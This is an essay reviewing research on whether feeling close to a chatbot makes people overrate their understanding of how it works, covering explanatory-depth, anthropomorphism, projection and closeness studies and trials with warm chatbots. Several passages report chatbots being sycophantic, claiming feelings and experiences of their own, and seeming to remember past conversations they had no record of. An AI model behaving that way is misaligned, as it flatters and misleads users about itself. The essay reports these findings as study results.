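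The GPT-4 group's results may also have more mundane explanations. Participants took an hour on average to finish a task that the researchers had expected to take thirty minutes, so some may have been tired and glad to accept the advice. The researchers also added this group later, as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, and its members may have differed from the other participants in ways unrelated to the chatbot.

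### Students explain ChatGPT

All these experiments used systems designed to explain their answers. ChatGPT is a general chatbot, and most people who form an opinion of how it works do so just by using it. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, applied the classic procedure to it in April and May 2023, about five months after its release. Their 170 participants were mostly university students, and none were majoring in computer science.

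After the standard training with sample explanations of a bow, the students rated their understanding of how ChatGPT works at 4.17 out of 7 on average. In the training, a 4 stood for a partial account of the mechanism, so this was a fairly bold claim for people without any technical background. Eighty of the students then had to describe how ChatGPT produces a response, from the first step to the last, and give the cause of each step. The instructions told them to consider how it selects, checks and words its information. Their ratings were significantly lower afterwards.

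Elsayed and Verheyen found that about 36% of the explanations described what ChatGPT does or how to use it. One student wrote, "I ask it questions and it answers me". These answers confuse using a thing with knowing how it works, even after the training and an explicit request for a causal chain. Some of these students may have been right to rate themselves highly as users. Others may have known that the question was about the mechanism but had nothing else to write.

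The other 90 students did not explain anything. They read a university's warning about handing in text from ChatGPT, and their ratings went up, so being asked twice probably does not lower people's ratings by itself. But no group explained something unrelated to ChatGPT, so part of the drop among the students who gave explanations may be the general loss of confidence that Meyers and colleagues found.

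More basically, nobody marked the explanations for accuracy, so the study didn't measure how much the students knew. Elsayed and Verheyen also excluded students who gave useless explanations, such as "It does everything". Some of these students probably weren't trying, but others may have had the largest illusions of understanding.

Explaining ChatGPT lowered students' confidence that they understood it, but did not make them any less willing to hand in its text as their own work. At the start, those who claimed to understand it better were more likely to say that they would do this (a correlation of 0.40). Cheating on an assignment is different from failing to check a chatbot's advice, but the result suggests that people who become less sure about how a chatbot works may not change how they use it.

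Some people imagine that AI systems work much more mechanically than a human mind. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research on an assistant that used a language model to find information. Its users commonly expected it to follow fixed rules, such as a decision tree or a database lookup. People who imagine this might be just as overconfident as those who imagine a thoughtful friend. People can therefore overrate their understanding of a chatbot without seeing it as human-like, although seeing it that way might also lead them to do so.

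### Newer tests with chatbots

No one seems to have published a direct repeat of Elsayed and Verheyen's experiment that uses a current chatbot. A repeat would be worthwhile because students have now had years to get used to chatbots and to hear about how they work. Two experiments from 2026 tested prediction instead, and both measured people's confidence as well as their accuracy.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer to it, then asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a slightly different question. After "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", for example, the second question might be about a sports car. In one phase participants saw only the first answer, and in the next they also saw GPT-4's explanation of it.

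With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. That is roughly fifteen more correct predictions out of seven hundred, which could easily be luck. Hong and Roth interpret the result more favourably, concluding that explanations help people anticipate what a model will do. The explanations were useful when they stated a rule that also covered the second question, but at other times they led people away from a correct prediction. For example, after GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant expected it to call police work dangerous.

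This study is the most direct evidence here of confidence exceeding understanding, because the same people reported their confidence and made the predictions. But the study is small, and because the explanations came in the second phase, participants may have grown more confident partly through practice. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and newer models may write explanations that are more useful for predicting their answers, more persuasive, or both.

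*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) came closer to everyday use. In the study, 246 people each held two open-ended ten-minute conversations, one with a helpful assistant and the other with a bolder character that was willing to role-play. Both ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Before and after each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on six traits, such as how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic it was.

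The researchers compared these ratings with measurements of the network's internal activity. To measure sycophancy, for instance, they had first recorded this activity while the network gave sycophantic replies and while it gave honest ones, and calculated the difference. They then checked how strongly that difference appeared just before the chatbot replied to a participant.

On a scale from −1 to 1, people's ratings after a conversation were typically off by about 0.6 to 0.7, which is about as accurate as marking the scales at random. That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers set the ends of each scale by the most extreme behaviour they could produce in simulations. A chatbot that struck everyone as very empathetic might have landed near the middle, so people could correctly see a chatbot as kind and still misjudge its place on the scale.

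Participants who had only the conversations to go on, as chatbot users normally do, felt significantly better able to predict what the chatbot would do by the end, although their ratings were still far off. Others saw a live or fixed display of the internal measurements during the second conversation, and their confidence did not rise significantly. This doesn't prove that the display held their confidence down, because a significant rise in one group but not another can occur by chance. It still seems that twenty minutes of conversation can make people feel they know a chatbot's character, though the instructions may have encouraged this by telling everyone to watch the chatbot's personality and try to form a mental model of it.

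Several other studies with similar titles are about people's overconfidence in their own knowledge or performance, not in their understanding of AI. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 students predicted how well they could answer four questions that called for an explanation, then wrote their explanations and rated them. Before predicting, some had asked a version of ChatGPT for explanations, others had read the same texts without a chatbot, and the rest had read nothing. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025) reports that interacting with ChatGPT magnifies the illusion of understanding. Both studies concern people's knowledge of the topics the chatbot explained. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes an Aalto University study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had performed.

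### Trust and familiarity

People can evidently overestimate how well they understand an AI system that has no warmth at all, such as a table of loan requests. To show that fondness for a chatbot causes people to overestimate their understanding of it, a researcher would therefore need to find that fond users do so more than people who use the same chatbot just as much but feel nothing for it.

Adding conversation to a system does not necessarily add rapport. People who discussed loans with the GPT-4 chatbot did not report being significantly more engaged than those who used the dashboard, so affection for the chatbot probably doesn't explain why chatbot users followed wrong advice so often.

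He and colleagues asked participants how readily they trust automated systems in general and how familiar they were with such systems. More trusting participants rated their understanding of the AI higher (correlations of about 0.34 on two of the questions) but did not do significantly better on the test. Those more familiar with such systems rated their grasp of the important facts slightly higher (0.13) but scored slightly lower on the test (−0.15).

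One would expect this pattern if trust and familiarity make people feel that they understand an AI without teaching them much about it. The evidence is weak, though. The correlations with familiarity are tiny and come from a table of dozens, some of which will look meaningful by chance. Participants answered questions about trust and their own understanding in the same set of questionnaires after the task, so anyone who tends to agree with questionnaire statements would have scored high on both. Trusting software in general is also quite different from growing fond of one chatbot over several months, and even the slowest group in these experiments spent only about an hour with theirs.

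## Why might feeling close to a chatbot feel like understanding it?

Tomas is fond of his chatbot and thinks he knows why it told him to turn down the job. Liking a chatbot doesn't tell him how it works, so if his fondness added to his confidence, something else must connect the two. Psychologists have found several possible connections, mostly by studying how people think about robots, doctors, roommates and spouses. Applying each one to chatbots requires a further assumption, and some of these assumptions are large.

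### Explaining a machine as if it were a person

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit, when they want to explain and predict what something does, and when they lack contact with other people.

The wish to explain is the most relevant here, because picturing something as human-like gives people a ready explanation for what it does. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 30 people a film of shapes moving around a screen. All but one described it as a human drama in which the shapes had motives and feelings. A viewer who sees only movements must keep track of many unconnected events. If he decides that one shape is chasing another, the events make sense together and he can guess what comes next.

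*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes experiments in which people anthropomorphised more when they had a greater need for an explanation. The more often their computers malfunctioned, for example, the more people credited them with minds. People also rated a robot as more human-like when researchers offered them money for predicting its behaviour.

Another of these experiments tested whether thinking of something in human terms makes people feel that they understand it. Participants watched short films of two machines (a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot), a puppy and some moving shapes. They described two of the four in human terms and the other two objectively, and felt better able to understand and predict the ones they had described in human terms. This supports the claim that a human-like mental model raises people's ratings of their own understanding.

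The experiment did not test whether people's predictions were better. Waytz leaves open whether anthropomorphism gives people real mastery or only an illusion of control. Thinking of a puppy as wanting to play may well help people predict what it will do, but it is hard to see how attributing wishes to an alarm clock would. Participants may also have been rating how satisfying they found the story they had just written.

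A chatbot writes "I" and gives reasons, so it should be easier to see as human than an alarm clock. It is less obvious what rapport would add. People who want company may think about a different side of a mind from people who want to predict it. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (Waytz and Young, 2014) reports a study in which 224 Americans imagined spending $100 million on studying an enemy country. Those who had to predict its actions spent about $66 million on studying its plans and intentions, and the rest on its emotions and feelings. Those who had to befriend it spent about $60 million on plans and intentions. The difference is small, and the study didn't test chatbots. But a lonely user might likewise wonder whether a chatbot cares about him and give little thought to how it weighs a salary against a father's illness. He would then see the chatbot as human-like without feeling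 any better able to explain its advice.

Long use might even make a chatbot seem less human-like. In an experiment with moving marbles, people who controlled the magnet that moved them rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while people without control did so more often. Users who have learned how to get the answers they want from a chatbot may similarly have less need to imagine a person inside it. If fond, experienced users felt that they understood their chatbots very well but described them in mechanical terms, picturing the chatbot as human-like would not explain that feeling.

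### Projecting one's own way of thinking

People tend to feel that they understand a judge's reasoning better than an algorithm's, even though they can't observe either. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, attribute this to projection. People imagine how they would make the decision and assume that the judge does something similar. They do this less with an algorithm because it seems less like them.

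The researchers tested this idea in two experiments with 400 people each. In one, about estimating the risk that a prisoner would reoffend if released, some participants read that ordinary people are good at this, which should encourage projection, and others read that ordinary people are very bad at it. In the other, about diagnosing arthritis from scans, some participants wrote about how they fundamentally differed from a radiologist or from an algorithm before rating their understanding. In both experiments, participants rated their understanding of either the human's process or the algorithm's from 1 to 7, tried to explain it, and then rated their understanding again.

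| | Human, before explaining | Human, after | Algorithm, before explaining | Algorithm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read that people judge the risk well | 4.64 | 3.26 | 3.96 | 3.23 |
| Read that people judge it badly | 3.76 | 3.29 | 3.99 | 3.08 |
| Did not list differences first | 4.17 | 3.11 | 3.23 | 2.72 |
| Listed differences first | 3.25 | 2.89 | 3.51 | 2.86 |

Discouraging projection lowered the first rating for the human by about 0.9 points but had no significant effect on the rating for the algorithm. After people tried to explain the decisions, their ratings no longer differed significantly between the groups, so the attempt apparently removed their extra confidence about the judge and the radiologist.

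These results may have explanations other than projection. Someone who reads that ordinary people judge risk well may conclude that the judge's job is simple, without imagining how they would do it themselves. Writing about how they differ from a radiologist probably reminds people of the radiologist's years of medical training, which is a good reason to claim less understanding. Young (2022) points out in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made* that people may also trust experts for other reasons, such as the long and competitive route to becoming a judge.

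A further experiment with 300 people linked projection to trust. Participants who had first listed their differences from a job recruiter rated their understanding of the recruiter's decisions at 4.58, compared with 5.61 for those who had not. They also reported less trust in a decision to reject them (3.63 compared with 4.05). The difference in rated understanding statistically accounted for most of the difference in trust. But participants gave both ratings in the same short survey, so the analysis can't establish that one caused the other.

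Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found a similar result in medicine. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, they report that people overrate their understanding of how doctors make decisions. People therefore felt that they understood doctors better than algorithms, which made them more reluctant to use an algorithm.

Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI*, also tested what people knew. They asked 130 people about either pharmacists or robots preparing medicines for a hospital drip. The average rating of understanding was 5.24 for pharmacists and 4.41 for robots. Participants then answered three multiple-choice questions, such as how many times the prescription gets checked. They got 1.14 right for pharmacists and 0.95 for robots, a difference that was not significant. Each question had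 three options, so guessing would have given an average of 1 correct answer. People felt they understood the pharmacists better, but they knew next to nothing about these details for either. The questions were rather obscure, though, and someone could have a good general idea of the process and still fail them.

None of these experiments varied how human the *algorithm* seemed. Applying projection to chatbots therefore assumes that when a program talks about a difficult choice as a person would, people treat it more like the judge than like the software that assesses prisoners. This is plausible, and rapport could strengthen the effect. Over months of sycophantic replies, a chatbot may come to seem more like its user, who would then naturally assume that it weighs things as he does.

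Projection would be a poor explanation if fond users still felt they understood a chatbot just as well after listing their differences from it. It also can't explain every illusion about AI. Participants rated their understanding of the algorithms 0.5 to 0.9 points lower after trying to explain them, too, although some of that drop may have occurred because explaining things generally lowers people's confidence.

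### Knowing someone for a long time

Couples and close friends usually think they know each other well. Swann and Gill (1997) tested this in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception* with dating couples who had been together for between three weeks and six years. One partner answered questionnaires about their self-esteem, abilities, sexual history and favourite activities. The other predicted these answers and said how confident they were.

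The predictions were better than chance but much worse than people thought. Of 37 answers about activities, people believed they had matched an average of 21.8 exactly, but they had matched only 10.8. People who felt more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires. By one measure, they were no more accurate on any of them, and by another, they were significantly more accurate only on activities.

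Couples who know each other badly may split up early, which makes it hard to compare long relationships with short ones. So Swann and Gill also followed 40 college students who had not known their roommates before the semester. After six weeks, the students' average confidence in their predictions had risen from 63% to 70%. The average correlation between predicted and real answers rose only from 0.42 to 0.47, which was not statistically significant. With only 40 students, the study could easily have missed a small improvement, so they may have learned something about their roommates. But students who spent more time with their roommates, confided in them more and liked them more were clearly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

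Swann and Gill think that confidence comes from the richness of an impression, meaning how much a person knows about someone and how well that knowledge fits together. But irrelevant details also add to richness. If a woman knows that her boyfriend gives to charity and goes to church, she may feel surer that he has had few sexual partners, although these facts are little evidence of that. In a third study, 55 people in relationships had five minutes to describe their partner's personality. Those in longer or more involved relationships had richer impressions, judging by these descriptions and by how fast they answered questions about their partner. People with richer impressions were more confident, and richness accounted for the link between their confidence and the length and involvement of their relationship.

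Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, studied how people who know each other well communicate. In one experiment, students moved objects around a grid, following instructions from a partner who could not see them all. For example, the partner might ask for "the mouse" when the student could see both a computer mouse and a toy mouse, but knew that the toy was hidden from the partner. Students wrongly moved the hidden object in 24% of trials with a friend and 15% with a stranger. They looked at it about equally often with both, but were slower to correct themselves with a friend. Savitsky and colleagues think people make less effort to consider a friend's point of view because they assume it matches their own.

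The researchers also tested 24 couples who had been married for 14 years on average. One spouse said an ambiguous phrase such as "What have you been up to?", which could express feelings such as suspicion, annoyance or friendly interest, and listeners chose between four meanings. Spouses did not do significantly better than strangers, but they were more confident that they had understood (6.17 compared with 5.18 on a scale from 0 to 10). Nicholas Epley, who worked on both this study and the three-factor theory, says in ConsumerAffairs' *Study* (2011) that closeness seems to create "the illusion of understanding more than actual understanding".

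His summary goes a little too far, because these tasks were unfamiliar to the couples. Gill and Swann (2004), in *On What It Means to Know Someone*, found that people can judge each other quite accurately in ways that help them get on together. For example, a husband may misread an ambiguous phrase in a laboratory but still know when his wife wants to be left alone.

Tomas could write for five minutes about his chatbot. It teases him about his cooking, often writes short lists and always asks after his father. These details make his impression of it richer, but they don't tell him whether its advice would have changed if he had sounded keen on the job. Some of his knowledge may be real, as a later section discusses. But predicting the chatbot's manner correctly could make him confident that he also understands its reasoning, which he has never tested.

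This step is less certain for a chatbot than for a roommate, because roommates tell each other about themselves, whereas most of what passes between Tomas and the chatbot is about Tomas. He may have a detailed impression of the conversations but only a vague one of the chatbot. If so, months of use might not raise his confidence as six weeks in a shared room would. This explanation would also fail if tests showed that users' understanding grew as quickly as their confidence.

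### Feeling understood

Psychologists have found that people grow closer when one shares something personal and the other responds with understanding, validation and care. They use the term "perceived partner responsiveness" for seeing someone respond this way. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Alessia Telari, Alessandro Gabbiadini and Paolo Riva that tested whether chatbots can produce the same effect.

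In the first experiment, 163 people in Italy chatted with a chatbot for eight minutes about anything they liked. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to be warm and empathetic and another to be factual and avoid emotional language, and they left a third in its standard setting. People felt closer to the warm version and credited it with a greater capacity for emotion. The standard version had much the same effect as the factual one.

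The second experiment, with 158 people, also varied what the chatbot asked about. It made small talk with some participants and asked others personal questions based on an exercise for creating closeness between strangers. The warm style again made people feel closer to the chatbot. Personal questions increased closeness only indirectly, by getting people to disclose more, which gave the chatbot more chances to respond supportively.

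Because the researchers decided who got the warm version, these experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's manner can make people feel close to it within minutes. But the researchers do not report whether people felt they understood the chatbot, which is the main question here. Someone who feels deeply understood by a therapist may still know that he has no idea how the therapist does it, and a user might likewise find a very perceptive chatbot more mysterious than a dull one.

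Some evidence suggests that the two feelings go together between people. In Savitsky and colleagues' experiment, married people felt that their spouses understood them better than strangers did, and that they understood their spouses better. But spouses differ from strangers in many other ways, such as how much they know about each other, so the experiment can't show that one feeling leads to the other.

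If feeling understood by a chatbot makes people feel that they understand it, the effect may work through the processes already described. A chatbot that seems to understand Tomas may seem more like him, which would encourage projection. It may also encourage a human-like mental model, as Weizenbaum suggested about ELIZA. Habit could also play a part. Understanding between friends is usually mutual, so a person who feels understood may not ask whether he understands the other in return.

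Of these explanations, this one depends most directly on rapport and has the largest gap in its evidence. It would be seriously weakened if a warm chatbot made people feel closer to it and better understood, but did not raise their ratings of how well they understood it.

### Fluent explanations and borrowed knowledge

People may also judge that they understand something because it was easy to take in. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) tested how a familiar-sounding language affects listeners' confidence. Italian and Mandarin speakers heard twelve ambiguous sentences in either Spanish or Northern Jiangsu Chinese, a dialect related to Mandarin. They spoke neither, but could read a translation of each sentence. They then chose which of four meanings the speaker had intended and said whether they thought they were right. Spanish speakers later did the same task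 in their own language.

| Listeners | Language they heard | Answers they thought were right | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian speakers | Spanish | 80% | 40% |
| Italian speakers | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 54% | 26% |
| Mandarin speakers | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 83% | 30% |
| Mandarin speakers | Spanish | 77% | 32% |
| Spanish speakers | Spanish | 89% | 42% |

Guessing would have given 25% accuracy. Everyone was overconfident, but listeners overestimated themselves more with the language closer to their own. The Mandarin speakers are the clearest example because the familiar dialect made them more confident but no more accurate. They couldn't have learned more about what the words meant from the dialect, since they had the translations anyway.

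A chatbot's explanation of its advice is easy to follow because it is clearly written, in the user's own language, and tailored to his situation. He may mistake this ease for an understanding of how the program reached its answer, which is different from understanding what the explanation means. The evidence for this effect with AI is mixed. In Hong and Roth's prediction task, GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence, but in He and colleagues' loan experiment, its fluent prose did not raise rated understanding.

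Access to someone else's knowledge can have a similar effect, as in the experiment with invented phenomena. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak) reports that the mere prospect of an explanation can give people the illusion that they understand how an algorithm works. Chatbot users always have this prospect, because they can ask "Why?" after any answer and know that they will get a reply.

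With most sources, such confidence is only premature. Someone who thinks he understands his boiler because he could call a heating engineer can call one and learn how it works. But if a chatbot's account of its own answer does not match the process that produced it, the user may get an explanation every time he asks and still know no more about that process.

Neither fluency nor borrowed knowledge depends on liking the chatbot. A cold chatbot that explains itself clearly should create the same feeling of understanding as a warm one. Rapport would matter only indirectly, for instance if people ask a chatbot they like for more explanations or read its answers less critically.

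### How to tell these explanations apart

An experiment could have a chatbot give everyone the same advice for the same stated reasons, but in a warm tone for some people and a neutral tone for others. The researchers would then compare how well the two groups thought they understood the chatbot. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Would warmth raise rated understanding if the information stayed the same? | Another way to test it |
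|---|---|---|
| Human-like picture | Only if it made the chatbot seem more human | Describing the chatbot as a program should lower the rating |
| Projection | Only if it made the chatbot seem more like the user | Listing differences from the chatbot should lower the rating |
| Rich impression | Hardly, in a single conversation | More conversations should raise the rating, even with a cold chatbot |
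| Feeling understood | Yes | Reading someone else's warm conversation should have little effect |
| Fluency | No | Putting the same reasons clumsily should lower the rating |
| Borrowed knowledge | No | A button for requesting reasons should raise the rating, even if nobody presses it |

If warmth did raise the ratings, the researchers would still have to work out why, because a warm chatbot may also seem more human and more like the user. They could separate some of these effects by comparing a kind chatbot that disagrees with the user's outlook on life with a cold one that shares it. The cold chatbot should get higher ratings if projection matters more, and the kind one should if feeling understood matters more, provided that people can feel understood by something that disagrees with them.

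Keeping the information the same is harder than it sounds. If a chatbot writes to Tomas that the move must be a painful thought with his father so ill, the message is kind, but it also reveals that his father's illness was part of the chatbot's input. The neutral version would have to mention the illness too. Otherwise the warm group would learn something real about the advice and might be right to feel more confident. The researchers would also need to test both groups, for example by asking them to predict the advice if a detail of the question changed.

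## Does a closer relationship change what people believe about a chatbot's workings?

No one seems to have published an experiment that varies how warm a chatbot is and then measures both rated and tested understanding. The loan experiments and the prediction tasks measured understanding but did not vary how close people felt to the program. Other researchers have varied closeness, in one case for a month with about two thousand people, but they asked participants whether the chatbot seemed human, caring or conscious, and hardly ever how they thought it produced its replies.

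These experiments are still the best evidence on the first claim in the chain, that rapport encourages people to think a chatbot works like a person. They differ in how much of a relationship they create. Some only describe chatbots as companions. In others, people talk to a warm chatbot for a few minutes, and in a few they talk to one for days or weeks.

### Calling a chatbot a companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, recruited 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI. A quarter watched no video. The rest watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that explained how language models learn from data. One video then presented the models as machines and described how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third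 presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 vs. 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 vs. 1.62), but not for physiological ones. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so people weren't just repeating what they had heard. Nine months later, 604 new participants showed the same effect.

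The first experiment suggests that thinking of a chatbot as a companion leads people to form other beliefs about it, including about how it thinks. But nobody in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so it can't show the effect of rapport.

People who had watched any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings than people who had watched none (4.95 compared with 4.47). Chen and colleagues suggest that any information about language models can make people more confident in their beliefs about them. Some of the extra confidence may have been justified, because all three videos taught people something true about training. The machine and tool videos made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted, but the companion video did not reliably do so.

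In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told some people that a chatbot was caring, others that the same chatbot was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives. After using it, people who believed that it had caring motives found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The effect was stronger with a more sophisticated chatbot. The researchers also found signs of a feedback loop, in which the user and the chatbot reinforce the user's belief. Someone who expects kindness, for example, may write more warmly and so get warmer replies that seem to confirm the expectation.

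In this experiment, the belief about the chatbot's inner life came before the better relationship, so some users outside the laboratory may also be fond of a chatbot because of beliefs they already held.

### A few minutes with a warm chatbot

Testing the effect of warmth itself requires changing the chatbot, not just its description. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They had 2,400 people in six countries each talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. For half of them, the chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. For the other half, it kept to facts and tasks. The researchers separately varied whether the chatbot had a human name, a casual tone and replies that arrived at varying speeds, or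 looked and sounded more like a machine. All participants knew they were talking to a language model.

Compared with the coldest and most machine-like version, warmth alone raised ratings of how human-like the chatbot seemed by 0.18 points on a 5-point scale. Warmth and human-like design together raised them by 0.39 points, but had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was. In a game where participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, they entrusted about as much to the most human-like version as to the least.

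The effects on trust differed between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in AI after using more human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less after using a version with a human-like design but no added warmth. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that a friendlier chatbot doesn't affect everyone's beliefs in the same way.

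*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports a similar split. A chatbot's warmth predicted how human-like it seemed and how similar and close to it people felt, while trust depended more on whether the chatbot seemed coherent. The similarity result gives some support to the projection account, but the experiment doesn't show whether people who felt similar to the chatbot also assumed that it reasons as they do.

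A four-minute chat about food is more like a friendly first meeting than a friendship, and it may be too short or trivial to change what people believe about how a chatbot works.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest trial of longer contact, with 2,028 British adults. Most of them talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. The researchers changed its manner by adding a learned pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. Adding the pattern made the chatbot "relationship-seeking". It joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user. Subtracting the pattern made it cold and formal. The researchers randomly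 assigned people to five versions, including the unaltered model.

The table shows how much higher the average ratings were with the relationship-seeking versions than with the cold ones.

| What people rated, from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Whether the chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| Whether AI assistants seem conscious | 11.0 |
| Whether they felt connected to the chatbot and understood by it | 10.3 |
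| Whether AI assistants really are conscious and have feelings | 4.9 |
| Whether the chatbot was helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |

On average, people still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, and most still believed that AI is not really conscious. But because participants were randomly assigned, the study is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change people's beliefs about AI in general, not just their feelings about one program.

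It is less clear that closeness caused the shift. The relationship-seeking versions talked about their own emotions and experiences, so some users may have believed them. Among the five versions, attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot and weaker with the most extreme one. If attachment produced the belief that AI is conscious, that belief should also have been strongest with the moderate version. Instead, it rose steadily from the coldest version to the most relationship-seeking one, as one would expect if people were responding to what the chatbot claimed about itself. But each version had only about 400 users, so the trial could have missed a small drop in the belief with the most relationship-seeking version.

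The added pattern also made the chatbot more sycophantic. In tests outside the trial, the rate of sycophantic replies rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the friendliest, although both settings were more extreme than any the participants used. Some users may therefore have come to like the chatbot because it agreed with them rather than because it was friendly.

Kirk and colleagues also tested 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot in only one session. A month later, the relationship-seeking versions had no significant effect on whether these people believed that AI is conscious (a difference of 0.9 points). The researchers conclude that such beliefs change only after repeated conversations. But this group didn't answer the question any earlier, so the conversation may have had an effect that wore off.

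People also did not grow steadily fonder of the friendly versions. They found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on the first day, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth conversation. People felt less understood by the chatbot with each week, especially if it was relationship-seeking, but they became sadder about the conversations ending, mostly in the final week. The researchers first asked people to rate the chatbot as a friend or a tool at the end of the first week, and these ratings did not change significantly after that. If people come to see a chatbot as more human-like as a friendship develops, this trial suggests that they do so early.

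### A chatbot that seems to remember

In this trial, the researchers added summaries of earlier conversations to the chatbot's input for half of the participants. For the other half, every conversation started with no record of the previous ones. Each week, all participants rated from 0 to 100 whether the chatbot seemed to remember their previous conversations.

People could mostly tell whether their chatbot had the summaries. The average rating was 83.6 with them and 33.0 without. But among people whose chatbot had no summaries, those with a relationship-seeking version gave ratings 13.2 points higher than those with a cold one. Kirk and colleagues call this "an illusion of personalisation".

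This is the most direct evidence that a friendly manner can give people a false belief about how a chatbot works. Whether a chatbot's input includes earlier conversations affects how it produces its replies, and this matters when people interpret its advice. Suppose Ines tells a chatbot that doesn't receive earlier conversations on Monday that she hates her job, and in a new conversation on Thursday asks it whether she should move to another city. If she thinks it remembers Monday, she may attribute its advice to what she said about her job, which had no influence on it.

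But people were asked whether the chatbot *seemed* to remember, and they could say yes while doubting that it did. A friendly chatbot may also have greeted people as if they had met before, which would have misled them however close they felt. The researchers did not ask how sure people were or whether they felt they understood the chatbot. The result therefore shows a mistake about the mechanism, but not the overconfidence that the hypothesis predicts.

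### Which comes first?

Other studies of longer contact are smaller and are useful mainly for what they suggest about cause and effect. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 people recruited at a university in Singapore talked to ChatGPT as a friend for five days and kept a journal for another five, in random order. After chatting, they rated the empathy of AI at 67.8 out of 100, compared with 51.6 after journaling. They also rated AI as somewhat more alive (3.28 out of 5, compared with 3.00).

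The researchers infer that people may come to see chatbots as living things without finding them more human-like, because the rating for human-likeness did not rise significantly. But that rating was 3.20 after chatting and 2.98 after journaling, a difference almost as large as the one for being alive. The study had too few participants to show whether the two effects differ. People also liked AI no better after the chatting week, so the conversations probably did not create much rapport. And because the comparison was with journaling, using any chatbot could have caused the differences, whether or not the conversation was friendly.

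For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American users of the companion services Replika and Character.ai about their beliefs about their companions, their feelings of rapport and friendship, how much they confided in the companions, and how attached they were. Nearly all of these measures were related to one another. When the researchers considered all the beliefs together, only belief in the companion's agency (its capacity to think, plan and act) consistently predicted how much of a relationship users felt.

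That result is more relevant to Tomas than most findings about consciousness because it links a felt relationship to beliefs about thinking and planning. But Hwang and colleagues assume that the beliefs lead to the relationship, while the first claim of the chain is that the relationship leads to the beliefs. They collected all the answers in a single survey, so the data fit either direction.

They then asked 110 of these users to chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot they had built. At first, users saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two became more alike. Users who thought highly of their own companion's abilities also tended to think highly of the new chatbot's. They may have been applying an old mental model to a program they had used only a few times. Some of what they carried over could have been correct, since all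 these chatbots run on language models. About a quarter of the users had dropped out by the fourth week, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked the new chatbot.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games, and 155 finished. They questioned people before the chatbot group had used Replika. In that group, people who wanted company more on the first day later saw the chatbot as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness had almost no correlation with seeing it as human-like (0.03). People who already thought AI had agency also saw Replika as more human-like.

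So users who grow fond of a chatbot already differ from others in some ways before the first conversation. A survey of people who have used a chatbot for months can't separate these differences from any effects of the relationship, which makes Kirk and colleagues' random assignment valuable.

### Does using a chatbot make people more realistic?

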